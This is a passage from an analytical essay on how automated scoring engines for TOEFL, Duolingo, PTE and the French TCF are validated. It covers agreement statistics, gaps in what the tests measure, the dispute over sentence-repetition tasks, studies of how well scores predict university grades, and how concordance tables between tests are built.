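| Engine with the average of two raters (ETS) | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| One rater with another (ETS) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Engine with one rater (calculated) | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| One rater with the average of two others (calculated) | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Engine with the true score (calculated) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One rater with the true score (calculated) | 0.92 | 0.98 |

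In a like-for-like comparison, the writing engine is slightly worse than a trained person, not slightly better, and the gap in speaking widens from 0.07 to 0.08. Both gaps are within the usual limit of 0.10, and both engines are far above 0.70.

The last two rows show that the engines track the true score equally well in writing and speaking. The difference between the sections comes from the raters, who are much more consistent on speech. PRMSE can be no higher than the square of the correlation with the true score, so the engine can explain at most about 80% of the variation in true scores in either section. A single rater could explain about 85% in writing and 96% in speaking. In speaking, the engine therefore leaves about 19% unexplained, roughly five times the rater's 4%.

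One likely reason is the repeated sentences, which people can easily check against the original but a speech recogniser can transcribe wrongly. However, Manna and colleagues give a single figure for all speaking tasks, so it is also possible that the engine does well on repeated sentences and poorly on the interview.

The published figure would be too high if the engine learned from the same ratings that ETS used to test it, because its scores would partly reflect those raters' errors. The manual does not say whether ETS kept the sample separate from the training data, although that is standard practice. It also does not say whether the sample includes answers that the engine would normally pass to a human rater. If the sample does include them, the scores that applicants receive may be somewhat more accurate than the engine's own.

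The manual also gives no QWK, exact agreement or SMD, so a reader can't check those thresholds. A correlation would not reveal that an engine scored every answer one point too low. For TOEFL, this error might do little harm, because ETS statistically links the raw totals to bands. Casabianca and colleagues note that the scale of the machine scores doesn't matter if developers equate them afterwards. Linking would not help if the engine scored only some test-takers too low, so developers also calculate the SMD for each group.

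### Duolingo's and Pearson's figures

Duolingo tested its writing engine on 2,460 test sessions and its speaking engine on 1,922. Like ETS, it compares each engine's scores with an average of human ratings and compares human raters with each other on single responses. The table shows the companies' figures side by side.

| Test | Writing: engine–human | Writing: human–human | Speaking: engine–human | Speaking: human–human | Human score used to test the engine |
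|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL iBT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.96 | Average of two raters |
| Duolingo English Test | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 | Average of the ratings for a session |
| PTE Academic | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.96 | Not given | Total over all of a person's answers |

Naismith and colleagues write that people rated one or two responses per session, so the TOEFL correction applies only approximately to Duolingo. If every average contained two ratings of the same answer, the single-rater figures would be about 0.82 for writing and 0.81 for speaking. If every average contained one rating, the figures would need no correction. Either way, the engines stay within about 0.05 of human agreement. The writing sample predates a task in which test takers summarise a conversation, so the figures do not cover that task.

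The manual describes correlations above 0.50 as large, citing the statistician Jacob Cohen's 1988 convention. That threshold is too low for a test that decides university places, because a correlation of 0.50 means the engine accounts for only a quarter of the variation in human scores. The correlations for Duolingo's engines exceed even the stricter threshold of 0.70.

Pearson's figures are the highest, but it calculated them differently. It added up each person's scores for grammar, vocabulary, content and so on across all their written answers, then correlated the engine's totals with the human ones. Totals agree better than single scores because errors on different answers partly cancel out. For example, if two markers correlated at 0.60 on single answers, their totals over five answers would correlate at about 0.88, assuming the person performed equally well on all five and the markers'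 errors were independent. So PTE's 0.88 does not mean that its engine scores a single essay better than TOEFL's engine, which has a correlation of 0.86. But totals are closer to what applicants receive, and a company could reasonably publish both.

The 0.96 for speaking is harder to interpret because Pearson gives no figure for agreement between human raters. In slides from 2018, Pearson reports lower correlations between machine and human scores for individual qualities, 0.81 for pronunciation and 0.82 for fluency, based on 158 cases. With so few cases, the true correlations could plausibly be between about 0.75 and 0.87. Pronunciation and fluency are the two qualities that the engine still marks alone in PTE's speaking tasks, so the lower figures are more relevant to the current test than 0.96.

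The headline figures are also old. They come from field tests that Pearson ran before it launched PTE in 2009, and they do not describe the present mix of engine and human marking. Pearson's website shows them next to response totals that roughly match the size of the original training set. Pearson says in its white paper that it validates engines on answers they have never seen, but it does not say how many such answers the PTE figures are based on. This matters because an engine nearly always appears more accurate on the answers it was trained on.

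### A high QWK with many wrong levels

Certificates and visa rules depend on a test taker's level, so applicants care whether the engine gets that level exactly right. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, using the TCF, a French test used for purposes including French citizenship and immigration to Canada. One of them works for France Éducation international, which runs the test. They trained eight engines on 27,683 essays covering all six CEFR levels, with two human ratings per essay.

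The engines reached a QWK of 0.88 or 0.89, far above the usual threshold, but they put only 54% to 60% of essays at exactly the right level. Nearly all of the mistakes were off by one level, which lowers QWK only slightly. Suppose essays are spread evenly over six levels and an engine puts 40% of them one level too high or too low. The average squared gap is 0.40, compared with about 5.8 by chance, so QWK is 0.93.

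QWK depends heavily on the range of ability in the sample. If the same engine, with the same 40% error rate, scored only people at B1 and B2, chance would produce an average squared gap of 0.5, and QWK would fall to 0.20. Universities often have to distinguish between neighbouring levels like these. A correlation or QWK from a sample that runs from beginners to near-native speakers is therefore weak evidence of how well an engine separates applicants close to the minimum score.

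Like the engine in the email example, the best French engine pulled scores towards the middle. It tended to place essays too high if they belonged at B2 or below, and too low if they belonged at C1 or C2. It classed only about 40% of C2 essays correctly and placed about 56% at C1.

Some of those errors may have been the raters'. Wilkens and colleagues ran the engines on another 961 essays, each rated by nine to 55 people. Measured against this much more reliable standard, the best engine's QWK rose to 0.92 and its exact agreement to 67%, with a large improvement at C2. Two raters picked at random for each essay did worse, with QWKs of 0.88 and 0.89 and exact agreement of 59% and 65%. The study therefore gives no reason to think that a single human rater would place people more accurately. With a QWK of around 0.9, a third or more of essays can still be at the wrong level, whether a person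 or an engine marks them. The TCF reduces the problem by combining three written tasks and using two raters for each.

The engines made some errors that people would not. Spelling and other word-level mistakes strongly influenced their scores, and they placed some essays at A1, the lowest level, that raters had placed two levels higher for their fluency and sentence structure. One badly misjudged essay contained misspellings such as "mont sanc" for "mon sac" (my bag). Another had "è" for "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem, though a French reader would understand it easily. France Éducation international now uses an engine together with human raters, who can also spot an essay that is off the topic.

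### What agreement can't reveal

Even perfect agreement would only show that an engine reproduces human judgement, including its faults. Pearson's white paper describes one such fault, "transfer of judgment", in which raters may give a smooth speaker a good mark for grammar even if the grammar is poor. The engine could have the same bias because it learned to score from human ratings, although Pearson presents automated scoring as the solution because the engine analyses each quality separately. If the raters gave smooth speakers extra marks for grammar, the engine could link features of smooth speech to the grammar score, which would increase its agreement with raters.

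Statistics that correct for rater error don't remove errors that raters share. The true score in PRMSE is the mean score from a very large panel, which averages out the errors that differ from one rater to the next. If the whole panel overrates long essays, or marks down an unfamiliar accent, the true score contains the same mistake. High agreement between two raters doesn't rule out shared errors either, because the raters usually have the same training and rubric.

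An engine can also reach the right score for the wrong reason. In the French essays, the number of errors correlated at −0.79 with the level, so an engine that mostly counted mistakes would rank most writers sensibly. It would misjudge a good writer who spells badly, or a weak one who writes only short, safe sentences. On French essays where the two raters had disagreed by two levels, the engines still followed measurable features of the language, while the raters seemed to draw on other information. This counts against Duolingo's claim that its engines base their scores on the same qualities as its raters.

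A scoring engine that relies on a substitute for quality does the least harm when that substitute stays tied to real ability, as it does among people who write naturally. The link can weaken once test-takers learn what the engine rewards, so a correlation with human ratings from a trial in which nobody tried to exploit the engine cannot show how it will perform once test-takers do.

Finally, rare failures are hard to detect from an average over thousands of answers. If a fault affected one answer in 1,000, ETS's sample of 1,914 writing answers would contain about two cases, which would barely change a correlation of 0.86. Among a million answers, the same fault would affect about 1,000.

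LANGUAGECERT, another English-test provider, has been more cautious about this sort of evidence. *Operational validation evidence for the LANGUAGECERT automated writing scoring system* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) presents its agreement results as a foundation for later work on precision and fairness, not as a definitive validation. The same caution applies to the TOEFL, PTE and Duolingo figures, which come from the companies that sell the tests. Pearson says no outside party has access to its scoring algorithms, so independent researchers could not repeat its comparison on new answers without its help.

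## Checking that the score covers the abilities claimed

Even when an engine agrees closely with human raters, its score can give a university too little information, because engines and raters can only mark answers to the tasks on the test. If no task involves summarising a lecture, even perfect agreement won't show whether an applicant can summarise one. Test researchers call this construct under-representation, which means the test leaves out part of the ability that people take its score to measure.

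Greater precision does not solve the problem. Suppose that studying in English depends equally on two abilities, handling single sentences and handling long stretches of speech and writing. A test measures only the sentence ability, with reliability r, and the two abilities correlate at ρ among applicants. If both abilities have a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 2 + 2ρ, and its covariance with the sentence ability is 1 + ρ. The share of the variation in overall ability that the score can explain is therefore:

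share = r × (1 + ρ)² ÷ (2 + 2ρ) = r × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

With a reliability of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.6 between the two abilities, the score explains 76% of the variance in the two combined. More sentence questions could raise this to 80% at most, while a test that covered both abilities would explain 85% with a reliability of only 0.85. But if the two abilities correlated at 0.9, the narrow test would explain 90% and be the better choice. Much of the argument over short, machine-friendly tasks is about the size of this correlation, ρ, which, like QWK, is usually higher when a sample covers a wide range of ability.

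### Setting the criteria beside the features

Anyone with the TOEFL manual can check whether the scoring engine's features cover what human raters look for. They can split the description of a top-scoring answer into separate requirements and, for each one, look for a published feature that would get worse if an answer failed only that requirement.

| Task | What raters look for | Nearest published features | What could slip through |
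|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Detail that serves the email's purpose | Number of sentences, coherence, similarity to the question | A long email on the right subject that never makes the request |
| Email | Varied sentences and precise, idiomatic words | Sentence variety, word frequency, correct word combinations | Little |
| Email | Suitable politeness, tone and order, with well-framed requests or criticisms | Hedge words, modal verbs | A rude email that contains "perhaps" and "could" |
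| Email | Almost no errors, apart from common typos | Errors in grammar, word choice, spelling and punctuation | Little, but the engine may count typos that raters forgive |
| Interview | An answer that is on topic and well elaborated | None for relevance; coherence and connecting words for elaboration | A fluent answer to a different question |
| Interview | Conversational pace with natural pauses | Speaking rate, pauses, hesitations | Little |
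| Interview | Clear pronunciation, with rhythm and intonation that convey meaning | Correct pronunciation, natural rhythm and stress | Natural-sounding stress on the wrong word |
| Interview | Accurate, varied language that expresses precise meanings | Range and rarity of words, grammatical accuracy | Correct sentences that say something vague |

The biggest gap is in the interview. One sample question is whether city governments should create more parks. If someone replied with a fluent account of a childhood holiday, a human rater would give it 0, the score for an answer entirely unconnected to the question. None of the published interview features would detect that the answer was off topic.

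Ren and Blackhurst (2026), in *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*, checked the same criteria against the same features. IELTS, a competitor of TOEFL, published their report. They found that the interview features do not explicitly represent relevance and elaboration. They argue that in the email task the engine captures content mainly through surface signs, such as length and overlap with the question.

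Their criticism of the interview is stronger than their criticism of the writing tasks, where similarity to the question is at least a crude measure of relevance. Manna and colleagues also present their lists of features as examples, so the engine may use an unlisted feature to measure relevance, or a separate filter may catch off-topic answers. ETS could settle this by running fluent answers to the wrong questions through the engine and publishing the scores.

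### What the new TOEFL leaves out

Ren and Blackhurst object more broadly to the tasks themselves. In January 2026, ETS removed TOEFL's integrated writing task, in which test takers read a short passage, heard a lecture on the same topic and had 20 minutes to write about both. Ren and Blackhurst call writing from sources "arguably the most consequential writing ability for tertiary study". By their count, the new test no longer assesses eight of the CEFR's descriptions of what a person at B2 can do with longer texts, such as combining arguments from several sources. B2 is the level universities most often require, and ETS still equates TOEFL bands 4 and 4.5 with it.

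A competitor has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but ETS published similar evidence itself. In *Testing Academic Language Proficiency* (2025), Sara Cushing, an applied linguist at Georgia State University, compared the previous TOEFL with the Duolingo English Test. She judged TOEFL the more academic test, partly because it had long reading and listening passages and required people to combine information from several texts. Nine months after the report appeared, ETS shortened the passages and dropped the tasks that combined them.

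The table draws on Manna and colleagues, Cushing, and Ren and Blackhurst.

| | TOEFL before 2026 | TOEFL now | Duolingo in 2024 | IELTS Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passage | About 700 words | Up to about 200 words | Up to about 250 words | 700–900 words |
| Longest recording | 700–800 words | 175–250 words | Up to 50 words at a time | About 270 words on average |
| Longest time for one written answer | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 40 minutes (recommended) |
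| Speaking and writing tasks based on a lecture or passage | 4 of 6 | None | None | None |

TOEFL's passages are now closer in length to Duolingo's than to those in the old TOEFL. But comparing TOEFL with IELTS weakens part of the case against ETS. IELTS has no writing task based on a lecture or passage either; it asks test takers to describe a chart or table and to write an essay. Its recordings are hardly longer than TOEFL's new academic talks. IELTS does have a clear advantage in long reading passages and extended writing. Ren and Blackhurst also wrongly criticise the new TOEFL for a read-aloud task it does not contain.

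ETS defends its mix of foundational and communicative tasks. According to Manna and colleagues, skills such as vocabulary and word order apply in every setting and predict overall proficiency, while the email and interview tasks show whether people can use those skills to communicate. Market research with nearly 250 institutions and 7,200 test takers had pointed to demand for an affordable, convenient test, and the design team had to deliver scores within 72 hours. ETS also broadened its claim about what the test measures, from English in college and university settings to English in academic and daily life. The new test may match that broader claim well but be less suitable for a university that cares mainly about lectures and essays.

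Scoring also influenced the choice of tasks. The new tasks come from an earlier test, TOEFL Essentials. While developing that test, ETS tried out new speaking and writing tasks on 570 learners and dropped several because they were hard to deliver or score. Manna and colleagues do not give this as the reason for removing integrated writing.

The mixture is weighted towards foundational skills. Filling in the missing letters of words accounts for 20 of the 35 raw points in Reading, putting jumbled sentences in order for 10 of the 20 in Writing, and repeating sentences for 35 of the 55 in Speaking. Even test takers who qualify for the harder version of Reading get only 10 of their 35 points from academic passages.

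Ren and Blackhurst conclude that old and new TOEFL scores are not directly comparable, and that tables equating the old scores with those of other tests no longer apply. The difference in content alone doesn't prove this, because scores on two quite different tests can still rise and fall together. But an applicant who is good with sentences and struggles to follow a long lecture could do better on the new test than on the old one, even if ETS has linked the two scales perfectly for the average person. Cushing (2026) also notes in *Beyond score correlations* that equating tables depend on the tests measuring comparable abilities. Universities need evidence about the new test before carrying over an old minimum score.

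### The dispute over repeating sentences

The claim that simple tasks predict complex ability is most contentious in speaking, where researchers were already arguing about it two decades ago. Ordinate, a Californian company, had developed PhonePass (later renamed Versant), a ten-minute automated test of spoken English taken over the telephone. *Computer Estimation of Spoken Language Skills*, by the test's developers Bernstein, Todic and colleagues, argued that people who judge speech can confuse language skills with social and cognitive ones. It described PhonePass's estimates of spoken language as relatively independent of those other skills and presented this as an advantage.

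In 2006 the applied linguist Christian Chun argued that PhonePass lacked authenticity as a test for employment. A person can repeat a sentence accurately without deciding what to say, adapting it to a listener or sorting out a misunderstanding, all of which matter at work. In Chun's view, the developers had tried to exclude much of what speaking involves.

Ryan Downey and colleagues replied in 2008 that such tasks draw on the automatic processing that underlies conversation. In this view, a speaker has to recognise words, work out the grammar and form a reply almost instantly, and anyone who finds this laborious has little attention left for the content. Repetition can reveal the difficulty because few people can remember a long sentence as sound alone, so they have to understand it and rebuild it. In ETS's sample task, set in a zoo, the sentences grow from "We have a variety of wildlife"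 to a 13-word one with a clause in the middle.

Chun answered again that year, but the two sides were largely arguing about different claims. Downey's argument supports the claim that the score comes from ability in English, while Chun disputes the claim that the tasks reflect real use, so both could be right. Manna and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Yan and colleagues as evidence that repetition strongly predicts general proficiency, which supports Downey. That finding does not show that someone who is good at repetition can hold a conversation. Ren and Blackhurst add that the task separates advanced speakers poorly, though they give no data for this.

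The dispute matters again because TOEFL now relies on repetition for most of its Speaking points. ETS partly met Chun's objection by adding an interview, but the interview counts for less. Someone who repeats all seven sentences perfectly but earns 2 out of 5 on each of the four interview answers, the level for a mostly unsuccessful response, gets 35 + 8 = 43 raw points. Someone who answers all four interview questions perfectly but earns 3 on every repetition gets 20 + 21 = 41. Few people have such uneven abilities, but the scoring ranks the weaker communicator higher.

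ETS's published figures do not show how closely the abilities to repeat speech and to answer interview questions are related. Manna and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for Speaking, based on how consistently people performed across the 11 answers. Under the usual formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of answers. Of the 55 possible pairs, 27 come from the same kind of task and 28 mix a repetition with an interview answer. If the same-task pairs correlated at 0.75 and the mixed pairs at 0.43, the average would still be 0.59, but the underlying correlation between the two abilities would be only about 0.57 (0.43 ÷ 0.75). The same reliability is also possible with an underlying correlation close to 1, in which case the heavy weight on repetition would do little harm. ETS could answer the question by publishing the correlation between the two parts, ideally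 for test takers near common minimum scores.

### What Duolingo's short tasks miss

Duolingo's test has attracted similar criticism for longer. *Comparison of IELTS Academic and Duolingo English Test* (Cushing and Ren, 2022) found that IELTS tasks drew on a wider range of mental processes in all four skills. Most Duolingo tasks depended on vocabulary and working out sentence structure rather than on understanding or producing longer passages. Cushing and Ren thought Duolingo's test was better suited to separating low, intermediate and high proficiency than to deciding university admission. Both tests appeared to be scored reliably, and their scores were correlated.

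The British Council, which co-owns IELTS, funded that study, and ETS published Cushing's 2025 comparison. Both reports found a competitor's test to be the narrower one. Much of their evidence comes from public documents and practice tests, so readers can check it, but neither study observed how real test takers approached the questions. The practice questions may also have been easier than the ones strong candidates get in the real test.

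In the interactive listening task, people hear one side of a conversation and choose written replies. In one practice test, the task was to ask a friend for advice about studying abroad, and Cushing could pick the correct opening reply from the written scenario alone. Cushing also describes a reading question about a man who blew a fuse, in which only one option mentioned a fuse. The wrong options mentioned, for example, a fax machine, because the software had taken them from other automatically generated passages. In the writing task, Cushing notes, a five-minute limit left little time to plan, organise or revise.

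These limits have different causes, though Cushing attributes them partly to Duolingo's commitment to automated question writing and scoring. The fuse question results from a fault in how the software generates wrong answers. The lack of long lectures is mainly a choice about length and format, since a computer can easily mark multiple-choice questions about a lecture, as it did on the old TOEFL. Scoring software constrains open-ended answers more directly. Duolingo's documents divide content into task achievement, relevance, effect on the audience, style and development, but the one feature they give as an example, similarity to the question, covers only relevance.

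Duolingo has since added tasks that respond to the test taker. In Interactive Writing, introduced in 2024, people write for five minutes, for instance about a time when something challenged them. Software compares the answer with a prepared list of themes and sets a follow-up question, such as how the experience required problem-solving skills. People then write for another three minutes. The follow-up gives them a reason to develop an idea, but they add to their text rather than reorganise it, and they still have no source to read and interpret.

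Duolingo's simulated conversation, which Cushing's comparison does not cover, tests interaction better than TOEFL's interview does. Its questions build on earlier answers, and its engine checks for key points. In TOEFL's interview, a recorded voice says "Good points" whatever the person has just said, and ETS lists no feature for the task that measures relevance. The simulated conversation partly answers the complaint that Duolingo does not test interaction, but it still gives people little chance to manage a discussion themselves by interrupting, disagreeing or clearing up a misunderstanding with someone who has their own aims.

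These additions do much less to address the criticism about extended academic language. An applicant could do well on both interactive tasks without following a five-minute lecture, reading a 700-word passage or explaining in writing where two sources disagree.

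## Comparing scores with later performance and with other tests

A test can leave out abilities that students need and still identify the applicants who will cope, because the abilities it measures may correlate with the missing ones. Researchers check this with predictive studies, which follow people after admission. They also compare the results of people who have taken two tests, so that institutions can treat, for example, a PTE score and an IELTS score as equivalent.

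Most predictive studies use grades as the outcome because universities already record them, but grades depend on subject knowledge, effort and how strictly a department marks as well as on English. Some researchers look instead at progression, meaning whether students receive a warning, go on probation or leave. That measure is cruder, but it matters more to a student than a fraction of a grade. Others ask lecturers and students to listen to test-takers and judge their speech, which isolates language better but doesn't measure how the test-takers would do on a course.

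English test scores usually correlate weakly with later grades. Ihlenfeldt and Rios (2022), in *A meta-analysis on the predictive validity of English language proficiency assessments*, combined 132 results from 32 studies and found an average correlation of 0.23, which means that scores account for about 5% of the variation in grades. They found no significant difference between IELTS and TOEFL.

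### Why the correlations are small

Universities have grades only for the students they admitted, who usually had fairly high test scores. This is called range restriction, and it can make a useful test seem to barely predict grades.

Suppose that test scores and later grades would correlate at 0.50 if a university admitted every applicant. Measure both in standard deviations, so that each has a variance of 1. The score then accounts for 0.50² = 0.25 of the variance in grades, and everything else accounts for 0.75. Now suppose the university admits only high scorers, whose scores vary half as much as those of all applicants. An extra point on the test still goes with the same improvement in grades, but the variance of the scores has fallen to a quarter. The score now contributes 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 to the variance in grades, while everything else still contributes 0.75. The correlation among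 admitted students is therefore:

√(0.0625 ÷ 0.8125) ≈ 0.28

For a true correlation r, and a ratio u between the spread of scores among admitted students and among applicants, the general formula is:

correlation among admitted students = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Researchers can reverse this calculation to estimate r. Isaacs, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the predictive validity of the Duolingo English Test*, did so for students who entered University College London (UCL) in autumn 2020, a few months after the university began accepting the test. Among 1,389 postgraduates on taught courses, the correlation between Duolingo scores and first-year grades was 0.09 before correction and 0.20 after. The size of the correction implies that scores varied about 2.2 times as much among all Duolingo test-takers as among UCL's postgraduates.

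The correction assumes that scores and grades have a linear relationship and that the university selected applicants on the test score. But a department may accept weaker English from someone with an outstanding academic record. Among its students, lower English scores would then go with stronger records, which could push the correlation between scores and grades to zero or below, and the correction doesn't fix this.

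Mixing subjects can have a similar effect. Within each of the three subject groups of UCL undergraduates that Isaacs and colleagues compared, students with higher Duolingo scores got slightly higher marks, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.12. Across all 492 undergraduates, the correlation was −0.05, because the subjects with higher language requirements gave lower marks. Students in physical sciences and engineering had an average Duolingo score of 121 and an average mark of 69.8, compared with 132 and 65.1 in social sciences and humanities.

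### Scores and grades at three universities

Two North American studies allow a comparison with UCL. McGehee and Isbell (2025), in *Relationships between English proficiency test scores and academic outcomes*, studied 397 international students who entered the University of Hawai'i at Mānoa from autumn 2022, when most teaching was in person again. Of these, 188 had submitted a test score. Tabassum's (2023) master's thesis, *Pandemic Precipitousness*, covered students at the University of Calgary during the pandemic. The table shows the correlations between test scores and grades, uncorrected for range restriction, with the number of students in brackets.

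| Students | Duolingo | IELTS | TOEFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, postgraduates | 0.09 (1,389) | 0.18 (1,617) | 0.15 (248) |
| UCL, undergraduates | −0.05 (492) | −0.08 (1,033) | 0.05 (182) |
| Hawai'i, postgraduates | −0.40 (17) | 0.50 (25) | 0.29 (43) |
| Hawai'i, undergraduates | 0.19 (57) | 0.24 (19) | 0.44 (16) |
| Calgary, all levels, over two terms | 0.26 to 0.33 (75) | 0.10 to 0.15 (1,161) | 0.07 to 0.09 (212) |

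No test was consistently the best predictor of grades. Duolingo scores predicted grades best at Calgary and worst among postgraduates at UCL and Hawai'i. The Hawai'i figures are very uncertain. With only 17 postgraduates, the true correlation between Duolingo scores and grades could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.74 and 0.10. Those students also all had grade averages above 3.1 out of 4, so there was little difference between them to predict.

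The effects are small even in the more reliable figures. Among UCL's postgraduates, a Duolingo score ten points higher was associated with a mark about 0.8 points higher out of 100, and an IELTS score half a band higher with a mark about 1.1 points higher. Students' marks typically varied by about seven points.

UCL's results for Chinese students are more troubling for Duolingo. Students from China, including Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, made up 1,089 of the 1,389 postgraduates with Duolingo scores. Among them the correlation was −0.04, and it was slightly negative in all three subject groups. Among the other 300 postgraduates, it was 0.21. Chance is unlikely to hide a real relationship in a sample of over 1,000, and correcting for range restriction would barely change a correlation so close to zero. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that applicants in China had no home-based alternative to Duolingo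 in 2020, so many may have taken an unfamiliar test and scored below their real level. They give no separate IELTS or TOEFL correlations for Chinese students, so it isn't clear whether the problem was specific to Duolingo.

The Hawai'i study includes people with low scores, which is rare. The university admits some applicants conditionally, with a Duolingo score as low as 90 or a TOEFL score as low as 61 (on the old 0–120 scale), and then tests them again to see if they need English classes. Among these students, TOEFL scores correlated with grades at 0.35, compared with 0.07 among those who scored high enough for unconditional entry. For IELTS, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.21. McGehee and Isbell infer that English matters more at lower levels, and that the minimum for unconditional entry is well placed, since scoring further above it made little difference to grades.

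Predictive studies are limited because a near-zero correlation between scores and grades among admitted students has two possible explanations. The test may measure nothing useful, or the university may have set its minimum well, so that everyone it admits has enough English and the remaining differences in score hardly matter. Telling these apart requires grades from people below the minimum, as in Hawai'i, though the extra English classes there may have changed the results. For Duolingo, the correlation among conditional entrants was 0.04, but with only 43 students it could plausibly have been as high as 0.33.

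### Grades of students who entered with different tests

A university that accepts several tests also needs to know whether equivalent scores on them lead to similar results. They did not at UCL, where postgraduates who entered with Duolingo scores averaged 65.8 in their first year, compared with 67.9 for IELTS and 70.0 for TOEFL. The undergraduate averages were 67.2, 70.0 and 72.2 respectively. Duolingo entrants scored roughly 0.3 of a standard deviation below IELTS entrants and 0.5 to 0.6 below TOEFL entrants.

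Isaacs and colleagues then compared people whose scores were equivalent to the same CEFR level, according to the test companies' tables. At C1, the largest group, postgraduates with Duolingo scores still averaged 2.3 marks less than those with IELTS scores and 3.9 less than those with TOEFL scores. The gap was similar among Chinese postgraduates alone, so the large share of Chinese students among Duolingo entrants does not explain it. At C2 the order reversed, but only 17 postgraduates had Duolingo scores at that level.

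Duolingo's table of equivalent scores may have been too generous in 2020, in which case UCL admitted students with weaker English than it intended. The company has since revised the table. Students who applied late in the cycle, after UCL started accepting Duolingo, may also have been academically weaker, and the cheaper test may have attracted poorer students, who tend to get lower grades for other reasons. UCL's data can't separate these explanations. Isaacs and colleagues conclude that, whatever the cause, Duolingo entrants may need a higher minimum score or more support. Most teaching that year was online and UCL had relaxed its assessment rules, so the gap may be a different size in a normal year. Duolingo commissioned and paid for the study, which makes an unfavourable result harder to dismiss.

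In Hawai'i, McGehee and Isbell found no significant difference in average grades between students who had entered with Duolingo, IELTS and TOEFL scores. Undergraduates averaged 3.37 with Duolingo, 3.31 with IELTS and 3.53 with TOEFL. The share of students who received a warning, went on probation or left also did not differ significantly. Among undergraduates, it was 21% for both Duolingo and TOEFL and 16% for IELTS.

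The Hawai'i result conflicts with UCL's less than it seems to. With both levels of study combined, the margin of error on the difference between Duolingo and IELTS entrants is about ±0.3 standard deviations, so the Hawai'i study could have missed a gap as large as UCL's. It would probably have detected a gap between Duolingo and TOEFL entrants as large as UCL's, but it found none. The results could differ because UCL is highly selective, while Hawai'i accepts 73% of applicants and includes students with much lower scores.

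The university in Hawai'i had exempted 56 postgraduates from submitting a test score, for example because they had studied in an English-speaking country. Ten of them (18%) received a warning, went on probation or left, compared with five of the 88 (6%) who had submitted a score. The difference is not statistically significant, but it suggests that universities should check their exemption rules as well as their tests.

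Duolingo says the Hawai'i study shows that its scores predict academic performance about as well as IELTS and TOEFL scores do. McGehee and Isbell are more guarded. They see no "immediate red flags" against accepting the test, but they note that the link with grades was visibly weaker for Duolingo among conditionally admitted undergraduates, and they suggest that universities may wish to re-evaluate their minimum Duolingo scores. The groups compared had only 16 to 57 people, so finding no difference between them is weak evidence that the tests are equivalent. Duolingo also highlights the 3.95 grade average of postgraduates admitted conditionally with its test, but there were only eight of them.

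McGehee and Isbell say they reached their findings independently of any test developer. Isbell discloses in the paper that he has received research funding from Duolingo, ETS and the British Council. Researchers at Duolingo ran their own comparison and found low correlations with grades for all three tests.

### Judgments of test-takers' speech

Correlations are much higher when people judge the language itself. Isbell, Crowther and Nishizawa, in *Speaking performances, stakeholder perceptions, and test scores*, asked 190 lecturers, administrative staff and students at a university to listen to 100 people taking the Duolingo test. The listeners rated how easy each speaker was to understand and how acceptable their English would be for undergraduate study, group work, graduate study and teaching. Correlations between these ratings and the speakers' official Duolingo scores and subscores ranged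 from 0.74 to 0.89. Listeners expected much more of a teacher than of an undergraduate, and lecturers tended to be more lenient than undergraduates or administrative staff.

These figures are much higher than those for grades because the speakers' scores varied more. *Second language speech comprehensibility and acceptability in academic settings* (Crowther, Isbell and Nishizawa, 2023), a companion paper on the same recordings, reports that the speakers' Duolingo scores ranged from 70 to 145, with a standard deviation of 17.3, close to that of all Duolingo test-takers. UCL's postgraduates had a standard deviation of 7.5. By the range-restriction formula, correlations of 0.74 and 0.89 would fall to about 0.43 and 0.65 in a group whose scores varied as little as UCL's.

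Averaging also helped. Each speaker had four recordings, and an average of about ten people rated each recording. Individual listeners agreed only weakly, but their averaged ratings were consistent. Reliability was about 0.3 for a single rating and about 0.8 for the averages. A score can therefore predict the general impression a speaker makes much better than it can predict a particular tutor's reaction.

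The main weakness is that the listeners heard recordings from the test, not the speakers in a seminar. A memorised answer that the engine scored highly could impress the listeners too. In an interview with Schaefer and Martin, *Language testing in changing times*, Isbell acknowledged that the study's link to real university speech was indirect, and called the evidence preliminary but important. Duolingo supplied the recordings, and Isbell has worked for the company as a consultant.

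Later work by Isbell and Crowther on TOEFL speaking tasks went further by including real academic speech. They found that students who did well on either of the two task types they studied also tended to speak well in academic settings, both simulated and real. ETS published their account, and Isbell's CV lists an ETS grant of about $95,000 for research with Crowther on the speaking tasks in TOEFL Essentials, the source of the new TOEFL tasks.

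### How a concordance is built

A concordance is a table showing which scores on two tests an institution can treat as comparable. To build one, researchers give both tests to the same people and match each score on one test to the score that the same share of them reach on the other. ETS uses this equipercentile method to link versions of TOEFL.

Scores on two tests are harder to compare if people take the tests months apart, because they may have improved in between, or if they have prepared for only one, because they will do worse on the other. *Establishing score concordance between the enhanced PTE Academic and IELTS Academic* (Hughes and Clesham, 2025) describes how Pearson tried to avoid these problems. In late 2024, 1,522 people in India, China, Australia and the UK took both tests within 90 days, on average 18 days apart. Pearson gave them practice materials for both tests and checked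 their official IELTS reports. In the core group of 1,109, equal numbers took each test first. Pearson added the other 413, who had already taken IELTS, after finding that including them barely changed the table matching PTE scores to IELTS scores.

Pearson ran this study on its own product. It also commissioned researchers at the University of Bedfordshire to compare the content of PTE and IELTS. They judged that the two tests measure comparable abilities overall, but found speaking and writing hard to compare because PTE combines skills that IELTS tests separately.

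*Aligning Scores of Language Proficiency Tests* (Ikeda, Clark and colleagues, 2025) had a better safeguard against bias. The owners of IELTS and TOEFL, who compete for the same customers, jointly tested 969 people, verified every score and had a third party match the results. The resulting conversion table covers the old TOEFL, so it can't be applied directly to the test that replaced it in January 2026.

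A concordance between two tests is meaningful when their scores correlate strongly and their content is similar. Even a well-built concordance can't prove that the tests measure the same thing, because the method needs only two lists of numbers from the same people and could just as easily link IELTS scores to height.

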